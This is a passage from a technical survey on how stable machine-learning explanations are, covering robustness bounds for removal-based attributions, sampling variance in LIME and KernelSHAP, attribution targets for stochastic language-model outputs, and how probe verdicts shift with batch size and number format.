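The contrast test is the most relevant of the three practical tests because it lowered the accuracy of these two networks by only about one percentage point. JPEG compression and speckle noise lowered it by 13 to 18 points, so some explanations in those two tests changed because the predictions changed.

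Newer networks still have this problem, but its severity depends heavily on the explanation method. On retinal scans under worst-case changes, AttnLRP scored between 0.96 and 1.00 for all four transformers, while LibraGrad scored between 0.29 and 0.59. A high score may also mean that the search missed the most harmful change, which is harder to find for some methods than for others.

Repetto and colleagues name SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks. Plain gradients scored only 0.29 on ResNet50 under worst-case changes. But SmoothGrad scores about 0.6 for four very different kinds of damage, possibly because it adds random noise. Two SmoothGrad explanations of the same unaltered image might also score about 0.6. Running SmoothGrad twice on the original images would show how much of the difference between explanations is due to the damage.

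### Attributions that remove features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive a limit for methods that remove features and compare the outputs, such as Shapley values and occlusion. They assume that the model has a finite Lipschitz constant L, which means that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. For an attribution φ they prove that

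‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

where d is the number of features. This version applies when fixed baseline values, or values drawn from the data without regard to the other features, replace the removed ones.

The proof has three steps. If an input moves by a small distance, the output changes by at most L times that distance, even when some features are missing. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so each feature's attribution changes by at most twice that bound. Finally, with d features, the distance between the original and new lists of attributions is at most √d times the bound for a single attribution.

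For the larger-reading network, L is 1 and d is 2. The patients are 0.0141 apart, so the limit is 2 × 1.414 × 0.0141 = 0.04. The Shapley values move by 0.0141.

A ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as the input changes. Its gradient has no such limit, because the slope jumps at the boundaries between the network's linear pieces. A small input change that crosses a boundary can therefore alter a gradient-based explanation while barely changing the prediction. Methods that remove features compare outputs, so they need only the output to change gradually for their explanations to be stable. Gradient methods need the slopes to change gradually, which is a stronger requirement.

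The limit is often too loose to be useful. For an image with 150,528 features, the factor 2√d is 776. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative, because L describes the steepest part of the model, which may be far from the input in question. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker condition, which requires the output to change gradually only for most pairs of nearby inputs. Even with a tight limit, the ranking could still change, as the example of the two patients shows.

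Some methods replace missing features with values that are likely given the remaining features. The factor L then becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how quickly the likely values change with the remaining features. M is zero when the features are independent and large when two features almost always agree, because a small change in one then sharply shifts the likely values of the other. Many researchers prefer this way of removing features because it avoids unrealistic inputs, but it weakens the guarantee on how much an input change can alter the explanation.

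The theorem seems to conflict with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's finding that LIME and SHAP were less stable than gradient methods, but several differences may explain this. Most of their tests on tabular data used random forests, whose output changes in steps, so there is no finite L and the theorem doesn't apply. LIME and SHAP also usually rely on random samples, while the theorem in this form assumes exact calculation. On images, LIME explains whole patches, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest makes it especially sensitive.

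### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that saliency maps change because the network itself is fragile, not because the maps are wrong. A saliency map measures how the score responds to tiny changes at one input. The maps before and after the input changes are both correct, because each measures the response at its own input.

The larger-reading network supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Its gradient is exactly right at A and at B, but the network is hard to call fragile because its score never changes by more than the largest change in a reading. If the score is meant to equal the higher reading, it should also depend on a different reading once the two cross. The claim of fragility is more convincing for image classifiers, because there is no obvious reason why invisible noise should change which parts of a picture identify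 a dog.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead want an explanation that remains valid around the input, so that people can use it there as a simple substitute for the model. The gradient at A does not meet this requirement. It implies that lowering the first reading by 0.05 would lower the score by 0.05, but the score falls by only 0.01 because the second reading then determines it.

The steadier Shapley values also fail this test. They give the two readings nearly equal importance at A, but raising the second reading by 0.005 has no effect on the score. They divide the score of 1.00 between the readings relative to a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually pointless to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each is meaningful only under its own assumptions.

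Ghorbani and colleagues treat an explanation as a measurement at one input, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat it as a guide to nearby inputs as well. The two positions are compatible if an explanation comes with the range over which it holds. For patient A, "only the first reading matters" is true until the readings cross, which takes a change of just 0.01. Plain saliency maps don't show this range.

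*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that the range matters because all measurements have limited precision, and an explanation should not depend on differences smaller than the measurement error. If the laboratory readings are accurate only to within 0.01, nobody can know whether a patient is really A or B, and the useful explanation is that the two readings are practically tied. Hancox-Li also argues that we normally expect similar cases to have similar causes, so an unstable explanation probably doesn't reveal a real pattern. This second argument is weaker for systems with thresholds, where the cause may really switch.

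Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Hancox-Li accepts that stability matters less for debugging a model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues that the properties an explanation needs depend on what it is used for. An explanation that smooths away the switch in the larger-reading network would hide how that network works.

What is at fault matters less when somebody has altered the input on purpose. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an explanation to decide where to take a biopsy. A manipulated image could lead the doctor to the wrong place, even if the saliency map correctly describes that image. The attack is also hard to notice because the diagnosis stays the same.

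Kiourti and colleagues designed their measure to distinguish faults in the model from faults in the explanation method, so it compares only similar images with similar scores. They point out that images that look alike to people may be very different to the model. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the label of about half the noisy copies of an image, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it for 85%. If the explanations of such copies differ, the model may be responsible. They argue that any instability that remains between similarly scored images comes from the explanation method.

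A model can reach equal scores in different ways. Patients A and B have similar readings and identical scores, so the test would count the change in the gradient as a fault, even though the gradient describes the network correctly at both points.

The theorem by Lin and colleagues also suggests that the two faults can't be fully separated. It limits the change in an attribution to the product of two factors, one for the method and one for the model. Shrinking every attribution towards zero can make the method's factor arbitrarily small, but the explanation is then uninformative. Lin and colleagues prove that the method's factor is exactly 2√d for every method of this kind that keeps each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest effect on the output. For these methods, the guarantee can improve only if the model's output changes more gradually.

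## How much do explanations computed by random sampling differ between runs?

LIME and most SHAP tools rely on random samples, so two runs can give different explanations for the same model, input and output.

### Where the randomness enters

LIME starts by making randomly altered copies of the input and running the model on them. Each copy gets a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, such as exp(−D²/σ²), where the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Before fitting the linear formula, LIME selects a few features, usually with a method called the lasso. The lasso typically adds one feature at a time, choosing the one most correlated with what the features already selected leave unexplained (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021, *S-LIME*).

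LIME's only random step is making the copies, but its feature selection can amplify small differences between runs. If two features have almost equal correlations, a slightly different set of copies can change which one LIME selects, and that affects the later selections too.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP tool, also fits a linear formula. It draws the background records, then draws sets of features and averages the model's outputs for each set over the background. The fit gives a set of s features out of d the weight

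(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has 0.125. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the sets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, call the weights the main difference between the two methods, since LIME's depend on a distance that somebody has to choose.

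KernelSHAP therefore has two random steps, drawing the background and drawing the sets. The sets need not be drawn at random if there are few enough features to use every set. The choice of background can change the Shapley values a lot. For patient A, with readings of 1.00 and 0.99, the larger-reading network has Shapley values of 0.505 and 0.495 when zeros replace the absent readings. If the background is instead a patient with readings of 0.50 and 1.05, the values become 0.005 and −0.055, and the second reading has by far the larger effect. Real tools average over many background records, but the average still depends on which records they draw.

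### A lead of 0.01

With the background fixed at zero, the first reading's exact Shapley value is 0.01 higher than the second's. A simple way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features in random orders and average each feature's contributions. In any single order, the difference between the two readings' contributions is far from 0.01. It is 1.00 if the first reading is added first and −0.98 if it is added second.

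The difference has a standard deviation of 0.99 for one order and 0.99/√n for the average of n orders. With 100 orders this is 0.099, ten times the true lead, and the estimate ranks the wrong reading first in about 46% of runs. For the right ranking in 95% of runs, the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

n = (1.645 × 0.99 / 0.01)² ≈ 26,500

Halving the lead would quadruple the number of orders needed. Sampling is unnecessary with only two features, but the same arithmetic applies to two nearly tied features among twenty, where exact calculation may take too long.

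After 100 of those 26,500 orders, each estimate already has a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to conclude that both readings contribute roughly 0.5. The other 26,400 would only establish which of two practically equal numbers is larger, so a tool should report such features as tied.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes grouping features into tiers when a full ranking isn't justified. It studies uncertainty from the outputs of decision trees rather than from sampling, but its warning against comparing features' separate intervals also applies here. Whenever random orders overestimate the contribution of patient A's first reading, they underestimate that of the second by the same amount. Treating the two errors as independent gives a standard error of 0.07 for the difference, but the correct value is 0.099.

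### Dataset averages hide the effect of the seed

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using two ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones and changing one setting at a time. When they changed only LIME's random seed, the heat maps had an average structural similarity of 0.55 to 0.71 (1 means identical), depending on the network.

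They also scored how accurately each map located the main object. For LIME on the ordinary ResNet-50, the average error was 0.30, and the error for a single image typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 between seeds. Papers usually report only the average over a dataset, where most of this variation cancels. If the seed affects each image independently, the average over 1,735 images has a standard deviation of 0.16/√1,735, or about 0.004. This makes the method look almost perfectly reproducible, even though a user explaining one image still faces a typical standard deviation of 0.16.

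The same cancellation affects one of their comparisons. Changing the number of patches into which LIME divides an image changed one accuracy score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. But this ratio compares averages over a dataset, where the effects of the seed largely cancel, while a different number of patches may shift most images' scores in the same direction. For a single image, the ratio could be as low as three.

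### How many samples are enough?

Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to choose the number of copies automatically. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably beat the runner-up again in a new run. If c₁ and c₂ are their estimated correlations and V is the variance of the difference for a single copy, it requires

c₁ − c₂ > z √(2V/n)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and the new one contain sampling error. If the lead reaches only z′ of these units, S-LIME generates about n(z/z′)² copies and starts again. A lead of 0.5 units with 1,000 copies, for example, calls for about 10,800. A limit on the number of copies stops the program from running endlessly when two features are tied.

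The table shows the average overlap between the lists of top features from 20 runs. The overlap between two lists is the number of features in both divided by the number in either. The breast cancer model is a random forest with 30 features. The sepsis model is a neural network that receives 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, so it has 600 features. Each pair of columns describes one patient.

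| Top features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the sepsis patient, two runs of ordinary LIME agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time. LIME used 1,000 copies in both tests, whereas S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, so the improvement takes more computation. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear formula with a few features may describe the sepsis network poorly, even if the formula is stable.

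Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach an interval to each attribution by treating the linear fit as a statistical estimate with a known error distribution. To test the 95% intervals, they computed each one from 100 altered copies and checked whether it contained the value obtained from 10,000. Depending on the dataset or image category, 91 to 97% of BayesLIME's intervals did, as did 88 to 98% of BayesSHAP's.

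The method can also predict how many more copies are needed to reach an interval of a given width. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, that number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest level of certainty tested and reached 20,000 at higher levels. A fixed default number of copies is therefore more than some inputs need and too few for others.

When Slack and colleagues also had the software choose the copies that the fit was least certain about, the explanations changed less between neighbouring inputs. The Lipschitz measure improved by 53% on average without using more copies. This supports the suspicion that sampling error caused part of the instability Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in LIME.

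*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) showed that KernelSHAP's estimates have negligible bias and approximately normal error, and gave a way to estimate the variance of that error. It also reduced the variance by pairing each sampled set of features with its complement, the set of all the other features. For patient A, this pairs the first reading with the second and gives the exact Shapley values immediately. With more features, the errors cancel only partly.

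Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranking directly. To separate features i and j, they estimate that each needs

n = (z / (φᵢ − φⱼ))² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

samples, where σᵢ² is the variance of a single sample for feature i. For patient A, with z = 1.96, this gives about 18,800 for each reading.

A program that keeps sampling until a test succeeds will produce too many false positives, because each test adds another chance of one. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this by using a test designed for repeated checks or by discarding the data from failed comparisons. S-LIME repeats its tests without such a correction, so its actual error rate may exceed the nominal one.

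The tests were applied to neural networks on five datasets, with 30 inputs each. Error rates stayed within the allowed limits, but the tests often confirmed few of the feature ranks. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications, they could not confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of the inputs when the allowed error rate was 5%. When it was 20%, they confirmed the top two ranks for the median input.

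### Sampling error in recent studies

Newer estimators need fewer model runs for the same accuracy. The method in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) draws sets according to their influence on the fit. The method in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) never draws the same set twice, so the sampling error reaches zero once it has used every set. *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that KernelSHAP's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and that, in its example, the theoretical error formula was already accurate with 256 samples.

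These improvements concern the choice of sets, but explanations also vary with the choice of background records. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times per input with 100 background records. One of their credit datasets has ten features, so KernelSHAP could use all 1,024 sets and only the background varied. For one neural network, the most important feature still differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A method that selects more representative background records reduced this to 32.0%.

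Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On a small diabetes dataset, using all 313 training records as the background nearly eliminated the differences. On the German Credit data, differences remained in about 9 to 13% of pairs for two neural networks even with the full background, because the data has 16 features and the tool could use only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible feature sets.

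Hwang and colleagues also compared the attributions by straight-line distance, which almost never exceeded their threshold for a notable change. Many attributions were small and probably close together, so small shifts were enough to reorder them, as with patient A. This reordering occurred even when confidence in the prediction was high.

Alice, the refused loan applicant, is an extreme case. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs of the explanation, the credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth and her existing credit lines from second to eleventh. None of her features ranked in the top three in at least four of the runs, while the median applicant had three features that did.

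LIME can also be fairly consistent. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran it ten times on each of 100 images and measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten most important patches. The average agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that fill the removed patches with realistic content averaged 0.852 and 0.723. These results are compatible with the lower similarity that Bansal and colleagues measured, because Bansal and colleagues compared whole heat maps, including the unimportant patches.

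Other recent work improves how the altered copies are chosen. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes GLIME, which draws copies from the neighbourhood of the input, and US-LIME, which also favours copies near the point where the label switches. It concludes that such methods reduce LIME's instability but do not eliminate it.

Averages of SHAP values over many people have another source of error, because the people in the dataset are themselves a sample. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values, which it says no earlier method provided.

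### What more samples cannot remove

Suppose LIME makes an unlimited number of copies of patient A's two readings, adds normally distributed noise to the readings in each copy, and weights all the copies equally. Then there is no sampling error, and each reading's coefficient equals the probability that it is the larger of the two in a random copy.

| Standard deviation of the noise | First reading | Second reading |
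|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

All three results are exact, but they differ because they describe the network over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and someone has to choose the size. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default kernel width as ¾√d, where d is the number of features. The default is therefore 3 for any model with 16 features, whether or not the model's output bends sharply near the input.

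*Green LIME* (2025) argues that the width should be small where the model bends sharply, but users often don't know where that is, and researchers have not settled on a method for choosing it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) says the choice is particularly difficult with many features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the width can change which features LIME selects. In a test on artificial data with eight features, LIME often selected features that had no local effect, but in one region, a neighbourhood a tenth of the size largely recovered the features that did have one.

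BayesLIME can partly detect this problem because it estimates the linear formula's error separately from the uncertainty of its coefficients. With more copies, the intervals around the coefficients shrink to zero, but the estimated error approaches the formula's true error. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the formula describes the model well.

Methods without a random step have the same difficulty. Bansal and colleagues used occlusion to explain how a network recognised a tennis ball 84 pixels wide. When the patches used to cover parts of the image were 29 pixels wide or smaller, the heat map was blank, because covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the score. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches produced a heat map that marked an area bigger than the ball.

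Several different explanations can fit about equally well, so choosing the neighbourhood that gives the best fit may not identify a single explanation. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared six ways of generating copies for 250 predictions on census data. Among the procedures that differed only in controlled ways, the coefficients changed without a comparable change in how well the formula predicted the model's output on new records.

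LIME's standard copies gave an average squared error of 0.0172 on new records, compared with 0.0064 for copies that drew the features' values jointly from the data. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies as unusual, but only 10.1% of real records. Because many altered inputs are recognisable, someone could build a model that behaves differently on them, so that these methods would not show how it treats real people.

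## What is being explained when the output is a random draw?

Feature attributions explain a number, such as a classifier's score for "flu". A language model returns text, so someone has to choose a number to explain before computing attributions. Sarpong and Commey list this choice first among the difficulties of explaining language models.

Suppose a prompt lists a patient's symptoms, including fever, and asks for a one-word diagnosis. The model answers "flu" with probability 0.7 and "cold" with probability 0.3. Without the word "fever", both probabilities are 0.5. The importance of "fever" can mean at least three things.

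| Target of the explanation | What it tells the user | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | Whether this particular answer depended on the word | One new answer per altered prompt, plus a record of the random numbers |
| The average over sampled answers | How the word shifts the model's answers in general | Many answers per altered prompt |
| The probability of one fixed answer | How the word changes the chance of this exact text | One pass through the model per altered prompt, plus access to the token probabilities |

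### One sampled answer

Deleting "fever" and asking again does not reliably show whether the word affects the answer. In the example, the answer changes half the time, but two answers to the unaltered prompt also differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so most of these changes have nothing to do with the word. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore rejects comparisons between two single answers.

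A better test keeps the randomness in sampling fixed. To sample a token, software can divide each token's score by the temperature, add a random number to each result, and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The software can then store the random numbers and reuse them with a changed prompt, as *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does.

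With the random numbers held fixed, every run that answered "cold" still does so without "fever", because deleting the word only makes "cold" more likely. Of the runs that answered "flu", 71% (0.5/0.7) keep that answer and 29% switch. This means 20% of all answers change, which equals the fall in the probability of "flu". A user whose run answered "flu" can replay the stored numbers to see whether that answer would have switched.

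The result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a change to the prompt makes them 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The second token is still 1.5 times as likely as the third. If the software uses a single random number between 0 and 1, as described earlier, a value of 0.75 selects the second token before the change and the third token after it. The Gumbel method can't make this switch, because it replaces a token only if that token has become less likely relative to its replacement. Both methods produce the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the model's outputs which one gives the right account of what would have happened.

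*Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the method to texts whose random numbers nobody stored. It generates numbers that would have produced the observed text, then reuses them to write altered versions of student essays. Reusing the numbers requires the token scores, which many hosted models don't provide.

### The average over sampled answers

With 100 answers to each prompt, the share of "flu" answers falls by about 0.2 when "fever" is missing, with a standard error of 0.07, which is enough to show that the word affects the answer. Detecting an effect of 0.02 equally clearly would require a hundred times as many answers.

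Longer answers rarely match word for word, so they have to be compared by meaning. Rauba and colleagues note that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice. They measure similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. To test a word in the prompt, they replace it with a close neighbour, sample answers to both versions, and compare the similarity between the two groups of answers with the similarity within each group. In one illustration, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

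A test of whether altering the prompt changes the answers should include the similarity within both groups of answers. Suppose the original answers are half "flu" and half "cold", and the altered prompt always gives "flu". If identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the average similarity is 0.5 within the original group and also 0.5 between the groups. A test that compares only these two averages would miss the change, but the similarity within the altered group, which is 1, reveals it. The distance that Rauba and colleagues compute includes all three averages, although their stated hypothesis compares only the first two.

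*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a permutation test to check whether two groups of answers differ by more than chance. The test mixes the groups together, divides the answers at random many times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If the result isn't significant, the test found no shift in meaning, as measured by the similarity score, but the answers may still differ in other ways.

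Estimating this target takes a lot of computation for models that write out long reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single written chain of reasoning is not enough to support claims about what caused a decision. In one experiment they generated 100 new continuations for each sentence, so a chain of 50 sentences would require 5,000.

### The probability of one fixed answer

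The model computes the probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, so a user with access to them doesn't need to sample. For a longer answer, the software feeds the finished text back into the model and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities.

Captum, a widely used explanation library, uses this log-probability as its default target, according to its documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes*. If the user doesn't supply an answer, the library generates one by greedy decoding, up to 25 tokens long. Someone who received "cold" at temperature 1 and forgot to enter it would therefore get an explanation of "flu".

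For one-word answers, this target is the same as an average in which "flu" scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. The two differ for longer answers because a fixed text's probability depends on its exact wording. If deleting a word from the prompt leads the model to write "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" instead of the original sentence, the original sentence's probability may fall sharply even though the advice is the same.

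Fixing the answer also raises the question of whether its earlier tokens count as input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", but the meaning comes from "black". Nguyen also computed integrated gradients for the answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, gave to 120 general-knowledge questions. The answer's earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The rest went to the standing instructions and tokens that only mark the format.

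Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and divided the attribution among only the prompt tokens, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The two top-five lists of prompt tokens overlapped by only 56% on average.

### How much the choice changes the ranking

Even for one fixed token, an attribution can explain several different numbers. Nguyen compared attributions for the token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations between them were only 0.47 to 0.62, and the lowest was between the attributions for the probability and those for its logarithm.

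This disagreement is surprising because a token's probability p and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At any single input, the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so plain gradients would rank the features identically. But p changes along the path that integrated gradients use, so the version based on p gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the attribution method.

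*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the log-probability of a fixed answer with five scores calculated from newly generated text. The model summarised news articles, and the explanations ranked phrases in each article. Rankings based on the log-probability had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with the other five, while those five had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another. In a question-answering test, the log-probability's correlations with the other scores were 0.44 to 0.47.

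They recommend the log-probability where it is available, because the phrases it ranked highest also had large effects under the other scores. Yet when they surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners, 64% preferred explanations based on one of the text scores and 31% preferred the log-probability. The survey measured how convincing the explanations seemed, so it is weak evidence about faithfulness. But unlike the log-probability, the text scores work with hosted models that return only text.

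### Shapley values from sampled answers

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens to Shapley values when every model output is a random draw. For each set S of features, they write a prompt that contains only those features, sample n answers and average their scores:

h(S) = (1/n) Σ κ(Rₛ, R)

Here R is a base answer to the full prompt, Rₛ is an answer to the shortened prompt, and κ is the similarity of their embeddings. The usual Shapley formula is then applied to h. The model answers even an empty prompt, so h(∅) need not be zero. The attributions should therefore add up to h(X) − h(∅), where X is the set of all features.

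This target is a mixture, because h averages over the model's answers but measures their similarity to one sampled answer, the base answer. If the base answer happens to be "cold", the attributions explain what keeps the model's answers close to "cold".

With a deterministic model, the attributions add up because the terms for every set between the empty one and the full one cancel. Each such set's value is added where a feature has just joined the set and subtracted where another feature is about to join, and the weights balance. Naudot and colleagues prove that this fails if the software samples new answers each time a set occurs in the formula. The two values for the same set then usually differ, and the difference remains in the total.

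Take two features, a and b. The value is 0 with no features, 0.3 with b alone and 1 with both. The value of a alone is random, and the software needs it twice. It draws 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second time:

φₐ = ½(0.6 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.65

φ_b = ½(0.3 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.40

The attributions add up to 1.05, but they should add up to 1. The error is half the difference between the two draws. If the draws had come in the opposite order, the attributions would have been 0.60 and 0.35, which add up to 0.95. Both draws come from the same distribution, so the error averages zero over many runs.

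Averaging more draws also makes the error smaller. If a single draw has a standard deviation of σ, and the software averages n draws each time it needs the value, the error has a standard deviation of σ/√(2n). With σ = 0.07, that is about 0.05 for one draw and 0.01 for 25. The error approaches zero as n grows, but no finite number of draws guarantees an exact total.

The cached variant of llmSHAP stores the value of each set the first time it is computed and then reuses it. The stored values form a fixed function, so Shapley's original proofs apply and the attributions add up exactly. If the cache holds 0.6 for feature a, the attributions are 0.65 and 0.35. If it holds 0.5, they are 0.60 and 0.40. Both pairs add up to 1, so neither explanation shows that another run would give different numbers. The attribution of a varies just as much between runs as it does without the cache. Naudot and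 colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is.

They present caching and repeated sampling as separate choices, but the two work well together. If the software draws 0.6 and 0.5, stores their average, 0.55, and uses it in both places, the attributions are 0.625 and 0.375. This takes the same two draws as the uncached calculation, but the total is exact and each attribution has half the variance. Repeating the whole calculation with an empty cache shows how much variation is left.

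Even with caching, attributions that add up perfectly can give credit to a word that has no effect. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature gets an attribution of zero if adding it never changes the value of any set. When answers are random, even an irrelevant word will rarely meet this condition, because the prompts with and without the word get separate draws. If all four values in a two-feature case have a standard deviation of 0.07, so does the attribution of an irrelevant feature.

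Caching also saves computation. With ten features, the uncached formula needs 10,240 evaluations and the cached one 1,024. Removing one feature at a time needs only 11, but the resulting attributions generally don't sum to the features' combined effect. Another shortcut calculates Shapley values within a window that slides along the prompt. For ten features and a window of three, it needs at most 64 different prompts, but two features that contribute equally can get different attributions because of their positions, such as 1/2 and 1/4 in one of the paper's four-feature examples.

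Naudot and colleagues compared the variants by asking OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, to name the most likely disease for lists of symptoms, with each symptom treated as a feature. They measured how closely each variant's attributions matched those of the uncached version using cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers. As the number of symptoms changed, similarity was most stable for the cached version, less stable for the sliding window, and most erratic when one symptom was removed at a time.

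The experiment covers one model, one kind of prompt and one low temperature above zero, at which answers vary relatively little. The uncached version served as the gold standard but is itself random, so it may be the source of a mismatch. Comparing two uncached runs would show how much similarity to expect. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the attributions, so the experiment can't show how large the errors in the total are. In the two-feature case, (0.65, 0.40) and (0.65, 0.35) have a similarity of 0.998, although only the second pair adds up to 1. Naudot and colleagues say that the experiment's main purpose is to illustrate their theory.

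### Explaining the spread of the answers

Sometimes the user wants to know why the answers vary. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) explain the entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread. Entropy is zero if the answer is always the same and one bit if two answers each occur half the time. Their method finds ambiguous phrases in a question, writes possible clarifications, and gives each phrase a Shapley value that measures how much clarifying it reduces the entropy.

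On average, a clarification can't increase entropy, so no phrase should have a negative contribution. But if the software samples separately for each combination of clarified phrases, the estimates can be inconsistent, which can make some contributions negative. Lee and colleagues avoid this by sampling answers only to fully clarified questions. Their example "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" has two ambiguous phrases with two readings each, so there are four such questions. The software sorts all the answers by meaning and averages over this shared pool to calculate every partly clarified case.

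Like caching, this method makes the numbers consistent by replacing some of the model's behaviour with a calculation. It assumes that the answers to an ambiguous question are a mixture of the answers to its clarified versions. If the model always interprets the question the same way, its real answers vary less than the calculated mixture.

### Probes on text that can change

A probe's results can also vary between runs if it reads activations while the model writes, because the text itself can differ. This can happen even with greedy decoding, since rounding depends on the batch size. A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt is always applied to the same text.

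In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to recognise positive film reviews or spam text messages. Khatri then tested them with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and with the number formats FP32, BF16 and FP16. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number that FP16 can store, so the results leave out that combination.

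Khatri counted changed verdicts by applying the same probe to the same example in two runs with different settings. These counts cover the probes trained on FP32 activations from each model's last layer. The table also shows how often verdicts changed, separately for runs that had produced the same tokens and runs whose texts had diverged.

| Position the probe reads | Verdicts changed | Where the tokens matched | Where the text diverged | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
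|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Only 0.076% of the verdicts changed at the prompt, but 12.9% changed at the 20th generated token where the text had diverged.

Average accuracy missed most of these changes because changes in opposite directions cancel, as they do in benchmark scores under repeated sampling. If 28 of 1,000 verdicts change, 13 to right and 15 to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.2 points. The actual changes were almost as balanced. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of about two at the prompt and nine at the 20th token. The balance across other messages is irrelevant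 to someone whose message a monitor flags in one run and passes in the next.

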